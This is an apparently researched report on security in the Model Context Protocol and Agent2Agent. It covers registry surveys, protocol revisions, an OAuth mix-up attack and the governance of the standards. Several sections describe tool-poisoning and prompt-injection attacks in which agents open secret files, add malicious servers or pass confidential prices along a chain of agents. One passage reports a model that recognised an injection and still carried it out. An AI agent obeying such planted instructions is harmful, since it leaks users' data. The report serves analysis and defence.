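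A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool labels explains why nobody can judge such risks one server at a time. An agent can leak data if it has access to private information, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A user may get each of these capabilities from a different server, and none of the servers' developers would know about the other two servers.

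Many flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, didn't check who was sending it commands, so an attacker could run code on a developer's computer. The Inspector's developers fixed this in version 0.14.1. In 2025, a flaw at the software company Asana mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI lists 34 threats to MCP systems and classifies 19 of them as conventional. Only seven are specific to MCP, and the other eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP systems.

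### The NSA's assessment

The NSA's May 2026 assessment compares MCP to early web protocols, which also had a "flexible and underspecified design" that gave developers freedom but left them unsure how to use the protocols safely.

The NSA's first criticism is that authorization, the check on whether a caller may do something, is optional. That is reasonable for a public weather service, but the NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone puts online without restrictions and later reuses for sensitive data about people at a location. The specification never requires the developer to add a login.

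The second criticism concerns sessions, which are series of related messages between a client and a server. The protocol didn't define how to connect a session to a person's identity, so each developer had to decide how. An attacker who took over a session could pass for the legitimate client. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions, so this criticism now applies only to older versions. Clients should now identify themselves in every request, but a program's name doesn't show which person it is acting for.

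The NSA's third criticism, the one Rashidi tested, is that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or access to new data without anyone asking the user again.

The comparison with the early web works for identity and consent, because MCP's maintainers can improve the protocol over time, much as web developers added encryption and better logins. It works less well for prompt injection, because browsers never treated sentences on a page as instructions.

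### How common the flaws are

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public list where anyone can publish a server. The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner looked for patterns that suggest a flaw, such as code that turns off logins, and reported serious flaws in 11.1% of servers.

Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. Only 7 of the 42 findings for one type of flaw, which lets an attacker slip a command into a server's input, were real. After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious flaw. Most of these servers are open to the network without proper access checks.

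The scanner found no tool poisoning. It would miss cleverly disguised instructions, but obvious ones like those in the published demonstrations must be very rare in the registry. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) found only 18 suspicious descriptions among 67,057 servers in six registries. But an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Kraishan warns that such differences may come from the scanners as much as from the servers. The two larger surveys make the low figure more believable, though a single poisoned server could still harm many people if it became popular.

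Changes after publication are far more common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed silently, for example with a new description in the registry while every identifier stayed the same. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their connection to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so the survey couldn't count changes to the text that models receive.

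In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of reading their code. In July 2026, he or she confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public Internet and tested 414 of them, finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, the login standard on which MCP's authorization rules are based. Those servers aren't necessarily unsafe, since some may use another kind of login or offer only public information.

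### How often models obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (2025) tested 20 AI agents with poisoned tool descriptions. The most vulnerable agent followed them 72% of the time, and many others more than 60%. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the test used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, and that more capable models were often easier to exploit. This may be because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

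For *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran a newer test in July 2026 that combined 18 models with 11 frameworks (software packages for building agents) and with OpenAI's programming interface on its own. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a fake secret. The user made a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as opening the secret file or trying to contact an address the researchers controlled.

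The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 valid tests, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models did much better than the previous generation, so greater ability doesn't have to make a model easier to exploit. But Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten tests, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction.

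The secret verifiably reached the researchers' address in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. This probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called a tool on the malicious server. The experiment's tool was a dummy that forwarded nothing, but a real attacker would have received whatever the agent put in the call.

The low rates may also understate the risk, because the attacks came from published research that newer models may have seen in training, and a determined attacker would invent new ones. If the 0.4% rate held, a poisoned tool installed by 100,000 people would still work on 400 of them.

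The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the twelve set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none inspected tool descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. Its developers hadn't designed this as a defence against poisoning, but the result shows that a firm rule against duplicate names would help.

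Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a simple scanner for suspicious tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool by name. Such a scanner is worth having, even though this one missed more than half of the scenarios.

Four organisations received five reports between them and rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the information unchanged. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control a server, and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said hosts should review tool calls. Each answer is defensible alone, but together they leave the user to catch an attack in text that the host may never display.

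### What the protocol can enforce

The Model Context Protocol's overview sets out principles of consent, privacy and tool safety, then states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". No specification can enforce its own principles, but a standards body can still require implementations to follow them in order to conform.

MCP does little to require user consent for tool calls. The overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" isn't binding because it isn't in capitals. The chapter on tools does use capitals, but it says only that there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a call, which is a recommendation.

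The specification is stricter about a technical detail. A server can mark a tool's input so that the client copies it into the header of a web request. If the mark breaks the formatting rules, a client that connects over the web MUST discard the tool. The maintainers could write a similar rule for changed definitions:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the complete definition, and stores it.
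2. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the client MUST NOT give the new definition to the model until the user has approved it.

The kit's maintainers rejected the report on changed tools, arguing that protection can't depend on "a notification the attacker controls". They were right about notifications, but a client can make this comparison without the server's help.

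A protocol can also require a server to check which user authorised a call, and a client to check that it is still connected to the same operator. It can require hosts to show the exact text that the model will receive and to keep a record of what the user approved. Testers can check compliance with these rules, for example by changing one word of a definition and seeing whether the host stops.

Such rules will still be needed as models improve. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, the browser interface for agents, and found that the ones that exploited gaps in the protocol worked almost as well on newer models as on older ones.

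The rules have limits. A server with a verified owner can still be malicious. The code behind a tool can change while its description stays the same, and a client cannot detect this on a remote server. A user may also approve a poisoned description because it looks harmless. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025) describes human approval as the main defence against harmful agent actions, and often the only one. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who see too many approval prompts start to accept them by reflex.

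A new prompt after every small edit would make this worse. Among the servers in Kraishan's survey that changed, the typical gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan proposes asking for consent again when a server moves to a different host, which would have affected only 4.2% of the servers with several versions. For other changes, the client could show the user what changed. This is a sensible compromise for the registry, but a tool's description needs the stricter rule because changing one sentence in it can create an attack.

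No protocol can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious sentence. The MCP project acknowledges this in its post on tool labels and says firm guarantees belong in the systems that grant access, carry messages or run the tools. For example, if an agent's GitHub access covers only one public project, a malicious bug report can't make the agent publish private code, even if the model follows the report's instructions. MCP can carry the request for that narrower access, but GitHub has to enforce the limit.

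## How the Model Context Protocol has been changed in response

Anyone can propose a change to MCP, and either of two Anthropic employees can veto it. Since the first version in November 2024, the maintainers have published four revisions. Most of their security work has gone into logins and access rights, and very little into protecting models from misleading text.

### Who decides

MCP had no formal rules for making decisions until 31 July 2025, when a Model Context Protocol (2025) post introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). They are modelled on the written proposals that the Python and Rust programming languages use. Each SEP describes a change and the reasons for it. A maintainer must sponsor the proposal before the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss it and vote.

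The Model Context Protocol's governance document lists six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers, who also belong to the core group. The Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the others and can veto any decision, though they should explain their reasons publicly. The document doesn't mention any way to appeal a veto, whereas objectors at the IETF have two months to appeal.

Seats in the Model Context Protocol project belong to individuals rather than their employers, a rule proposed to prevent any single organisation from capturing the protocol. The core group includes Clare Liguori of AWS, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, but both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post announced Delimarsky's promotion in April 2026, four months after Anthropic gave the protocol away.

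The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI, received MCP. The protocol is now part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company whose policies cover matters such as trademarks. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and the change needs support from two thirds of the Core Maintainers and approval from LF Projects. The rules give the foundation no vote on the specification.

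At the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Soria Parra said that "little has actually changed" in how the project governs itself, although the foundation's members now give the maintainers more direct feedback from companies that use MCP. Anthropic can no longer change the rules without the foundation's consent, but its employees still make the final decision on security fixes.

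### Security changes since 2024

The maintainers identify each revision by its date:

- **November 2024:** The first version had no rules for logins, so each developer decided how a remote server would identify its callers.
- **26 March 2025:** Optional authorization rules, based on the login standard OAuth, gave remote servers a common way to check callers. Servers could also label a tool as read-only or destructive.
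- **18 June 2025:** Clients now had to name the server for which they wanted an access token. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the aim was to stop issuing tokens that any server might accept.
- **25 November 2025:** Clients gained a new way to identify themselves, through a document at a web address they control. Servers could send users to a web page to enter a password, which kept the password out of the AI application. This revision also made the governance rules official and set up a rating system for the official software development kits.
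- **28 July 2026:** The maintainers removed sessions, added a check on where a login response comes from, and tied each client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. They also adopted a policy for retiring features.

*Anthropic's MCP Changelog Reads Like a Bug Bounty in Slow Motion* describes the changes to MCP as a year of quiet patching, with release notes that make it look like routine maintenance. The complaint has some merit. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* reports that companies keep citing the June 2025 token rule as new in July 2026, and warns that this mistake can lead security teams to set the wrong priorities.

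### The July 2026 revision

In older versions, a client and server began with a handshake, and the client then included a session ID in every message. The July revision removed both, so each request is independent. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can create its own identifier and return it to the model, which includes it in the next call.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement says this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier. That visibility is also a security drawback, since a prompt injection could cause the model to pass the identifier to a stranger. A careful server would still check that the caller owns the basket.

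Older versions also let a server send its own requests to the client over a connection that stayed open. TechInformed reports that the NSA considered attacks by this route harder to trace. Now a server can make requests only in reply to a client's call. The server replies that it needs more input, and the client repeats the call with the input attached. The database service Supabase plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A malicious server can skip this confirmation, as a malicious page can in WebMCP.

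Requests sent over the web must now name the tool in a header as well as in the body, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the whole message. But an attacker could name a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. The specification has a new error code for requests in which the two names differ.

Another change to the Model Context Protocol could lead to repeated payments. Its official changelog says that if a connection breaks before the response to a request arrives, clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID". This could mean that clients have to retry, or only that clients that do retry must use a new ID. Either way, a shop can't recognise the second attempt by its request ID and might charge the customer twice. The shop's developer can avoid this by adding an order number to the tool's inputs, but the changelog mentions no requirement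 to do so.

The list also contains no new rule about tool descriptions. A host can still accept a changed description without asking the user again, which is the weakness the WhatsApp demonstration exploited.

### How the issuer check stops a mix-up attack

OAuth lets people give an application access to an account without telling it their password. They log in at an authorization server, which sends their browser back to the application with a short-lived code. The application exchanges the code for an access token. In a mix-up attack, the application sends the code to the wrong authorization server.

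Suppose an employee uses an AI application that can connect to the company calendar, with logins at login.employer.example. The employee then adds a free translation tool whose developer is an attacker and whose logins go through login.attacker.example. Without the new check, the attack has five steps:

1. The application notes that it expects an answer from login.attacker.example and sends the employee's browser there.
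2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to login.employer.example, with a request for calendar access in the application's name.
3. The employer's server recognises the employee, approves the request and sends the browser back to the application with a code.
4. Nothing in the response shows who issued the code. The application assumes it came from the attacker's server and sends it there.
5. The attacker exchanges the code at the employer's server and can now read the calendar.

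The fix adds a value called "iss" to the response in step 3. This value identifies the authorization server that issued the response, and the application compares it with the name it noted in step 1.

| | Response from the employer's server | What the application does |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | A code | Sends the code to login.attacker.example |
| With the check | A code and iss = login.employer.example | Finds that the names differ and stops |

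The attacker never receives the authorization code. The issuer value doesn't need a signature to protect it from tampering, because an attacker who could alter the response would already have the code and wouldn't need a mix-up attack, as Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain in *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*.

RFC 9207, which the IETF published in 2022, defines the check and cites a 2016 formal proof that it works. An application that uses only one authorization server doesn't need the check, so many developers could ignore the problem for years. But an MCP host can encounter a new authorization server each time the user adds a tool, and any of those servers may belong to an attacker.

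Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed the check for MCP on 25 March, and it became part of the specification four months later. Lauber rejected creating a separate MCP field because developers already had tools for the existing one and experience with it. The other known defence gives the application a different return address for each authorization server. That doesn't suit MCP's preferred way of identifying clients, because the client's document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every server the client might connect to.

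The maintainers saved years of work by using a finished IETF standard, but they can't make authorization servers adopt it. Under the specification, these servers SHOULD send the value, and clients MUST check it when it arrives. If the employer's server doesn't send it, the attack still works. Lauber expects that a later version may change the SHOULD to a MUST.

Some suppliers are ready. Duende Software (2026) says its authorization server includes the value by default, and LoginRadius' *Authorization Response Issuer Identifier (RFC 9207)* describes the same behaviour in its service. Applications may also need changes, because they have to pass the value from the browser to the MCP kit. If they don't, the kit will reject logins from any authorization server that advertises support for the check. Some honest users will see a failed login, but the developer will notice the mistake, as Thomson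 and Schinazi recommend.

The check does nothing for servers without OAuth, which were the large majority in Padilla's tests.

### The new deprecation policy

Before 2026, developers couldn't predict how long a feature would last. The maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in June without deprecating it first. They also deprecated HTTP+SSE, an older method of connecting over the web, in March 2025 but set no end date. At a meeting in New York on 31 March 2026, large implementers called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

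*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) proposed three states for a feature: Active, Deprecated and Removed. Anyone who wants to deprecate a feature has to write a SEP that gives a reason, tells developers what to use instead and sets a period of at least twelve months, starting when the revision that marks the feature as deprecated comes out. After that period, the Core Maintainers may remove the feature from a new revision, but they don't have to.

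For example, the July revision deprecated Sampling, which lets a server use the client's language model. Sampling can't be removed before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. Delimarsky chose a twelve-month minimum to cover two six-month release cycles, one for software development kits to support the replacement and one for application developers to switch to it. One cited precedent was the IETF's 2021 ban on TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

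API Evangelist (2026) calls the policy "genuinely good", but also discusses a suggestion that services for AI agents may not need such caution, because a model can adapt to a changed tool much as a person adapts to a redesigned website. A model may be able to adapt to changes in a tool's inputs, but the client that waits for a protocol handshake is ordinary software and can't adapt if the handshake never comes.

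The maintainers didn't apply the new policy to the removal of sessions and the handshake. As Zuplo points out, they deleted both outright in the same revision that adopted the policy. Developers had some warning, since a release candidate came out on 21 May, ten weeks before the final version.

The official accounts of the policy also disagree in places. The July announcement gives developers a year to move away from HTTP+SSE, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) register of deprecated features allows its removal three months after the policy's adoption. Developers planning an upgrade should assume the earlier date. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecation policy*, a page for the official PHP kit, says that removing a feature requires a second SEP, although the policy says it doesn't.

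The Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* lets the Core Maintainers shorten the twelve-month deprecation period to as little as ninety days in a security emergency. The feature must have a vulnerability that cannot be fixed in place, and there must be a published security advisory or documented attacks.

Ninety days is quick by the IETF's standards, but the period can start long after a flaw is found. A flaw that researchers have reported privately doesn't qualify until someone publishes an advisory or attacks begin. The feature must also be officially deprecated first, which happens only when a new revision comes out. If an attack became public just after one revision and the next came six months later, the feature could stay in the specification for about nine months. The maintainers could publish an extra revision, though the policy doesn't mention one.

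The policy covers only the specification, so SDK developers could disable an unsafe feature before it is removed from the specification, as FreeBSD's developers did with the IPv6 routing header. The July register listed no features removed under the policy, and the emergency exception remained untested.

### The dispute over running commands

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command such as "python myapp.py". The official kits run whatever command the application gives them. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX, which sells security software, pointed out that the kits run the command before finding out whether it starts an MCP server, so a command that deletes files would delete them before producing an error.

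This is harmless if the application's developer wrote the command, but dangerous if an outsider can supply it. The interface of Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections, but its servers also accepted local ones. The researchers altered a request and ran their own commands on Letta's production servers. They also found 915 publicly accessible copies of LangFlow, a program owned by IBM, where an attacker could run commands without logging in.

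In the code editor Windsurf, the attack began with prompt injection. A malicious web page led Windsurf's agent to add a new server to its configuration file, and the server's command then ran without further action by the user. OX also considers several other editors and coding agents vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but Windsurf was the only editor in which the attack required no click.

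OX estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable and cited more than 150 million downloads of the affected software. The download count is a poor measure of the danger, because a program that uses the kit is exposed only if an outsider can influence the command. The researchers also ran commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 reports to individual projects, which is stronger evidence. SecurityWeek reported that more than ten serious vulnerabilities had been patched, but OX's table marks only three of its ten entries as patched.

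According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes a rival approach, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how local servers work, adding, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* quotes only one word from Anthropic on the record, "expected", and attributes the rest of the company's position to OX.

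According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, checking the command that starts a malicious local server would not contain it, because the server can already run any code. The policy states that the local connection "is not a sandbox". Cantina notes that the project asks applications to get explicit consent and set up sandboxing before they start a local server.

Other companies agreed with Anthropic. LangChain said application developers should check input from untrusted sources. The developers of Cursor, a code editor, said its users have to accept changes to the configuration file. ARMO observed that Jupyter, a popular tool among data scientists, has run commands from configuration files since about 2015, and that the Dev Containers feature in some code editors can run them when a user merely opens a folder. These comparisons show that the design is common, but the Dev Containers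 behavior is itself a risk.

OX objected that Anthropic "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer", and gave the example of Flowise, another platform for building agents. Flowise's developers had allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX's researchers bypassed these protections in one step because npx, one of the allowed programs, can itself run other commands.

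Flowise is weaker support for OX's case than it seems, because one of OX's proposed fixes was a list of permitted commands in the official kits. That list would have to include programs like npx and Python, which start many ordinary MCP servers, so attackers could bypass it in the same way. OX also proposed a setting, named something like "allow unsafe command execution", that developers would have to switch on. The setting wouldn't stop an attack, but it would warn developers who had never considered where the command came from.

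OX Security also suggested that developers write a list of permitted commands and let users choose from it. A stranger could then submit only a choice from the list, much as a parameterized database query treats user input as data, not instructions. This would work well for a platform like Letta, but it would be a poor default for a desktop application, whose users need to add servers that its developer has never heard of.

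Anthropic's position is therefore reasonable for desktop applications but less reasonable for web platforms. When several experienced teams make the same mistake with a kit, the kit's design probably makes that mistake easy. Anthropic could have added a separate, safer function for web platforms without affecting desktop applications. Instead, according to flyingpenguin, it updated its security documentation to say that local connections "should be used with caution".

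### Kits, tests and the registry

A new default in an official software development kit reaches developers who never read the specification. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the kits a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so there are far fewer developers than downloads, but the kits clearly reach a large share of developers.

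The rating system gives kit maintainers a reason to keep up. Maintainers of kits in Tier 1, the highest level, must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers whose programs use them. A kit that persistently fails to mark them can lose its Tier 1 rating. The four kits in Tier 1 at the time, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the July revision on the day it came out. A kit for Rust supported it in beta. The Model Context Protocol blog later announced that the Ruby kit had joined Tier 1 after passing all the conformance tests for both versions the project uses to score kits.

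Conformance tests check whether software follows a standard. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* describes a rule that a SEP changing the standard can't become final until the test suite covers it. This improves on the usual practice at the IETF and Unicode, which leave implementers to judge their own conformance. It also forces authors to avoid requirements that no one can test, such as "sanitise tool outputs".

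The published scores cover only the kits, though, and an application built with a perfect-scoring kit can still be unsafe. For example, an application can use a Tier 1 kit and still hide half of a tool description from its user. Kits will also have safe defaults only if their maintainers want them, and the maintainers have rejected the reports about changed tool definitions.

Adoption beyond the kits is harder to measure. Cloudflare supported the July revision in its own agent software from the first day, Amazon offers it in its agent hosting service, and Anthropic has been adding it to Claude's products. All three are large companies with staff to do the work. Their announcements don't show how many applications check the issuer value or how many old servers still use sessions.

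The server registry could reach developers who don't use an official kit, because it can refuse to list unsafe servers. But when OX submitted a test server with a harmless imitation of an attack to eleven MCP registries, nine accepted it. OX called for signed descriptions from developers with verified identities.

The official registry still lets anyone publish, and a server listed there can move to a different host while keeping its name, as Kraishan found. The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group has taken up how a server could prove what it is before a client connects. Any check in the registry would miss a server that a user adds by copying a command from a web page.

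## Which bodies set rules for agent messaging, and what governments add

MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents, which have their own models and are often run by other companies. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that the maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

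### How one agent gives work to another

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work together without seeing each other's tools or plans. Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent wants a wholesaler's agent to quote a price for 200 boxes of gloves:

1. The clinic's agent downloads the wholesaler's agent card from a fixed location on the wholesaler's website. The card lists the agent's name and skills, the types of connection it accepts and the login it requires.
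2. The clinic's agent picks the first connection type on the list that it can use, and sends its request along with its credentials.
3. The wholesaler's agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has a number and a state such as "working".
4. If it needs more information, it changes the state to "input required" and asks. The clinic's agent replies under the same task number.
5. When the quote is ready, the wholesaler's agent attaches it and marks the task "completed".

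During a long task, the clinic's agent can repeatedly ask for the task's status, hold a connection open, or give a web address where the wholesaler's agent can notify it. The last option is risky for the wholesaler, because a malicious client could give the address of a machine inside the wholesaler's private network and use the wholesaler's server to reach it. Ghumare notes that servers should therefore refuse to call private addresses.

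Anyone can read the card, but the agent behind it normally requires a login. In the 2025 version of the specification, Google required servers to authenticate every request using the method declared in the card, and let the two companies arrange how the client got its credentials. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists support for certificates on both sides of a connection, newer OAuth logins and a way to verify signatures on agent cards. Signatures remain optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

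The card has the same weakness as an MCP tool description. An agent choosing between suppliers reads the skills listed on their cards, and Ghumare describes the examples there as "closer to product copy than to documentation". If a language model makes the choice, a card's owner can word the card to sway the model or hide an instruction in it.

### How an instruction travels

Suppose the wholesaler has run out of gloves, and its agent asks an online marketplace's agent for some. A seller there has written in a product description that buyers must send the prices they currently pay before they can get a quote. The marketplace's agent mistakes this for a marketplace rule, sets its task to "input required" and asks for the prices. The wholesaler's agent doesn't have them, so it puts its own task in the same state and asks the clinic's agent.

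A regular supplier now asks the clinic's agent about an order the agent placed. The agent finds the confidential price list in the clinic's files and sends it, and the two other agents pass it on to the seller.

Each agent trusted the request because it trusted the agent that delivered it, although the words came from a stranger. Every login check succeeded, and nobody stole a password. According to *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* (Liu, 2026), participants at a March 2026 discussion named this kind of attack, carried in the content of a message, as one of the main risks to agents. They also listed the loss of security information when a request crosses from one organisation to another.

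### What signatures and delegation records would stop

If the wholesaler signs its card, the clinic's agent can detect whether someone has altered it, for example to send orders to a different address. This only works if the clinic knows which key is the wholesaler's, because an impostor can sign a fake card with their own key. In the price list case, all the cards were genuine, so signatures would have changed nothing. Lin (2026) points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that a card is not an authorization decision. The company running an agent still has to decide which cards to trust and which remote agents its agent may contact.

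A recorded chain of delegation would help more. Each agent would add a signed entry recording who asked it to do what, and the record would travel with the request. The software around the clinic's model could then detect that the question about prices came from the marketplace, and enforce a rule that contract prices go only to direct suppliers. If the list leaked anyway, the clinic could use the record to begin tracing the leak.

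Delegated permission can also carry limits. If the clinic authorises one order of gloves for up to €2,000, and each agent can pass on only that permission, no agent further along can use it to buy ventilators. These limits wouldn't have protected the price list, because the clinic's own agent had permission to read it and sent it itself.

The record would also stop at the marketplace's agent. The seller is not an agent and signed nothing, so the record would show who delegated the task but not who wrote the sentence about prices. The wholesaler may not want its customers to know where it buys. If the wholesaler could remove the marketplace's name from the record, it would protect its business but hide information the clinic needed.

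No agreed format exists for such a chain. Liu's minutes link to three Internet-Drafts that propose ways to record the actors, the model's inferences and the original intent. In the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Stephen Farrell, a long-standing participant in IETF security work, doubted that anyone had shown how to pass such complicated authorization information safely. The IETF scheduled a session at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco on a possible charter for work on auditing, including how auditing differs from ordinary logging.

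### Who is writing the rules

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than outsiders might expect. For example, the IETF's AI Preferences group is working on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but not on enforcement or on identifying the programs that visit a site. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on identification.

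The newest IETF group is DAWN, short for Discovery of Agents With Names. According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (DAWN)* (2026), participants met on 21 July to discuss whether to form it. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows that the group was active with an approved charter by 22 October. Its task is to let software find an agent and learn a minimum of public facts about it, such as how to reach it and what services it offers. For example, a visitor's phone might find all the agents in a shop, or customers might find all of a company's agents.

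DAWN's initial charter excludes searching the wider Internet, ranking agents, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. The clinic could use DAWN's protocol to find the wholesaler's agent, but would have to decide by other means whether to act on its requests.

A second group, agentproto, has had a harder start. It is a proposed group for agent communication, and 368 people attended a meeting about it on 23 July, according to the IETF's attendance list. In January, according to Raggett (2026), the plan included a complete protocol for agents to work together, which would have done much of what A2A does. By July, the main proposal was a layer beneath A2A and MCP that would track long interactions between several agents. If a traveller said "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", the layer would help every agent involved stop the right part of the work.

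In nonbinding votes, the participants favored forming a group by 154 to 51 but judged the proposed scope wrong by 124 to 38. DAWN's October charter lists agentproto as an example of another working group it will coordinate with, but a passing mention is weak evidence that the IETF had approved agentproto by then.

The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed twelve related Internet-Drafts in July 2026, one of which had already replaced another. All were individual drafts with no official standing. One of them, Rosenberg and Jennings (2026), *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, sorts agent communication into three kinds: with people, with tools and with other agents. Rosenberg and Jennings see no clear need for new standards for communication with people, since people already talk to agents by phone and chat.

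W3C's work on agent messaging is also not on the standards track. Its *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* plans to write specifications for how agents discover one another, prove their identities, describe their abilities and communicate securely. The group met about once a month in the winter of 2025–26, according to a summary by Chang, one of its chairs. In December, it discussed why agents in an exchange need to authenticate each other, and left a proposed change to its text open for review until early January.

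Flanagan's finding is harder to apply here because the W3C group, DAWN and A2A all deal with how agents find one another. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another individual draft, also compares methods from open-source projects and from 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. It identifies conflicts between the approaches as well as overlaps.

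| Work | Where | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 and MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Published specifications |
| Agent discovery (DAWN) | IETF | Working group with an approved charter |
| Agent communication (agentproto) | IETF | Proposed in July; only individual drafts at that time |
| Framework by Rosenberg and Jennings | Submitted to the IETF | Individual draft |
| Survey by Jimenez and colleagues | Submitted to the IETF | Individual draft |
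| Authentication draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Submitted to the IETF | Individual draft |
| AI Agent Protocol | W3C community group | Work outside the standards track |

### An identity system made from existing standards

The authentication draft in the table, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has authors from Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They argue that developers keep reinventing existing methods, and that the results won't work together. They treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running piece of software, and apply the standards that companies already use to identify workloads rather than proposing a new protocol.

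In their scheme, the clinic's purchasing agent would get exactly one identifier, in a format from WIMSE, an IETF working group on workload identity. Many companies already use a compatible system called SPIFFE. Before issuing a credential, the clinic's identity system would check where the agent was running and whether its software was the expected version. The credential would prove cryptographically that the agent controlled the identifier, and it would expire soon to limit how long a stolen copy could be used.

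The clinic's agent could then prove its identity to the wholesaler while setting up the encrypted connection. But many companies route traffic through a gateway that ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so the wholesaler's agent might see only the gateway's identity. In that case, the clinic's agent would put the proof in the message itself. OAuth would handle permission, including what a person had delegated to the agent, and the agent's records would show whom it acted for.

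API keys are fixed passwords that many programs use to call online services. Kasselman and colleagues, who are security specialists, call them an "antipattern" because they last a long time and don't show who is using them. A2A nevertheless lets agents use API keys. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* even allows sending a key as part of a web address, where it can easily end up in a server's logs.

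Reusing existing standards helps because developers already have tested libraries for OAuth and SPIFFE, and defences against known attacks already exist, such as the issuer check that MCP adopted from a finished RFC. Participants in the March side meeting agreed that agents should reuse existing standards as far as possible, but they disagreed on whether an agent's identity should be more like a workload's or a person's.

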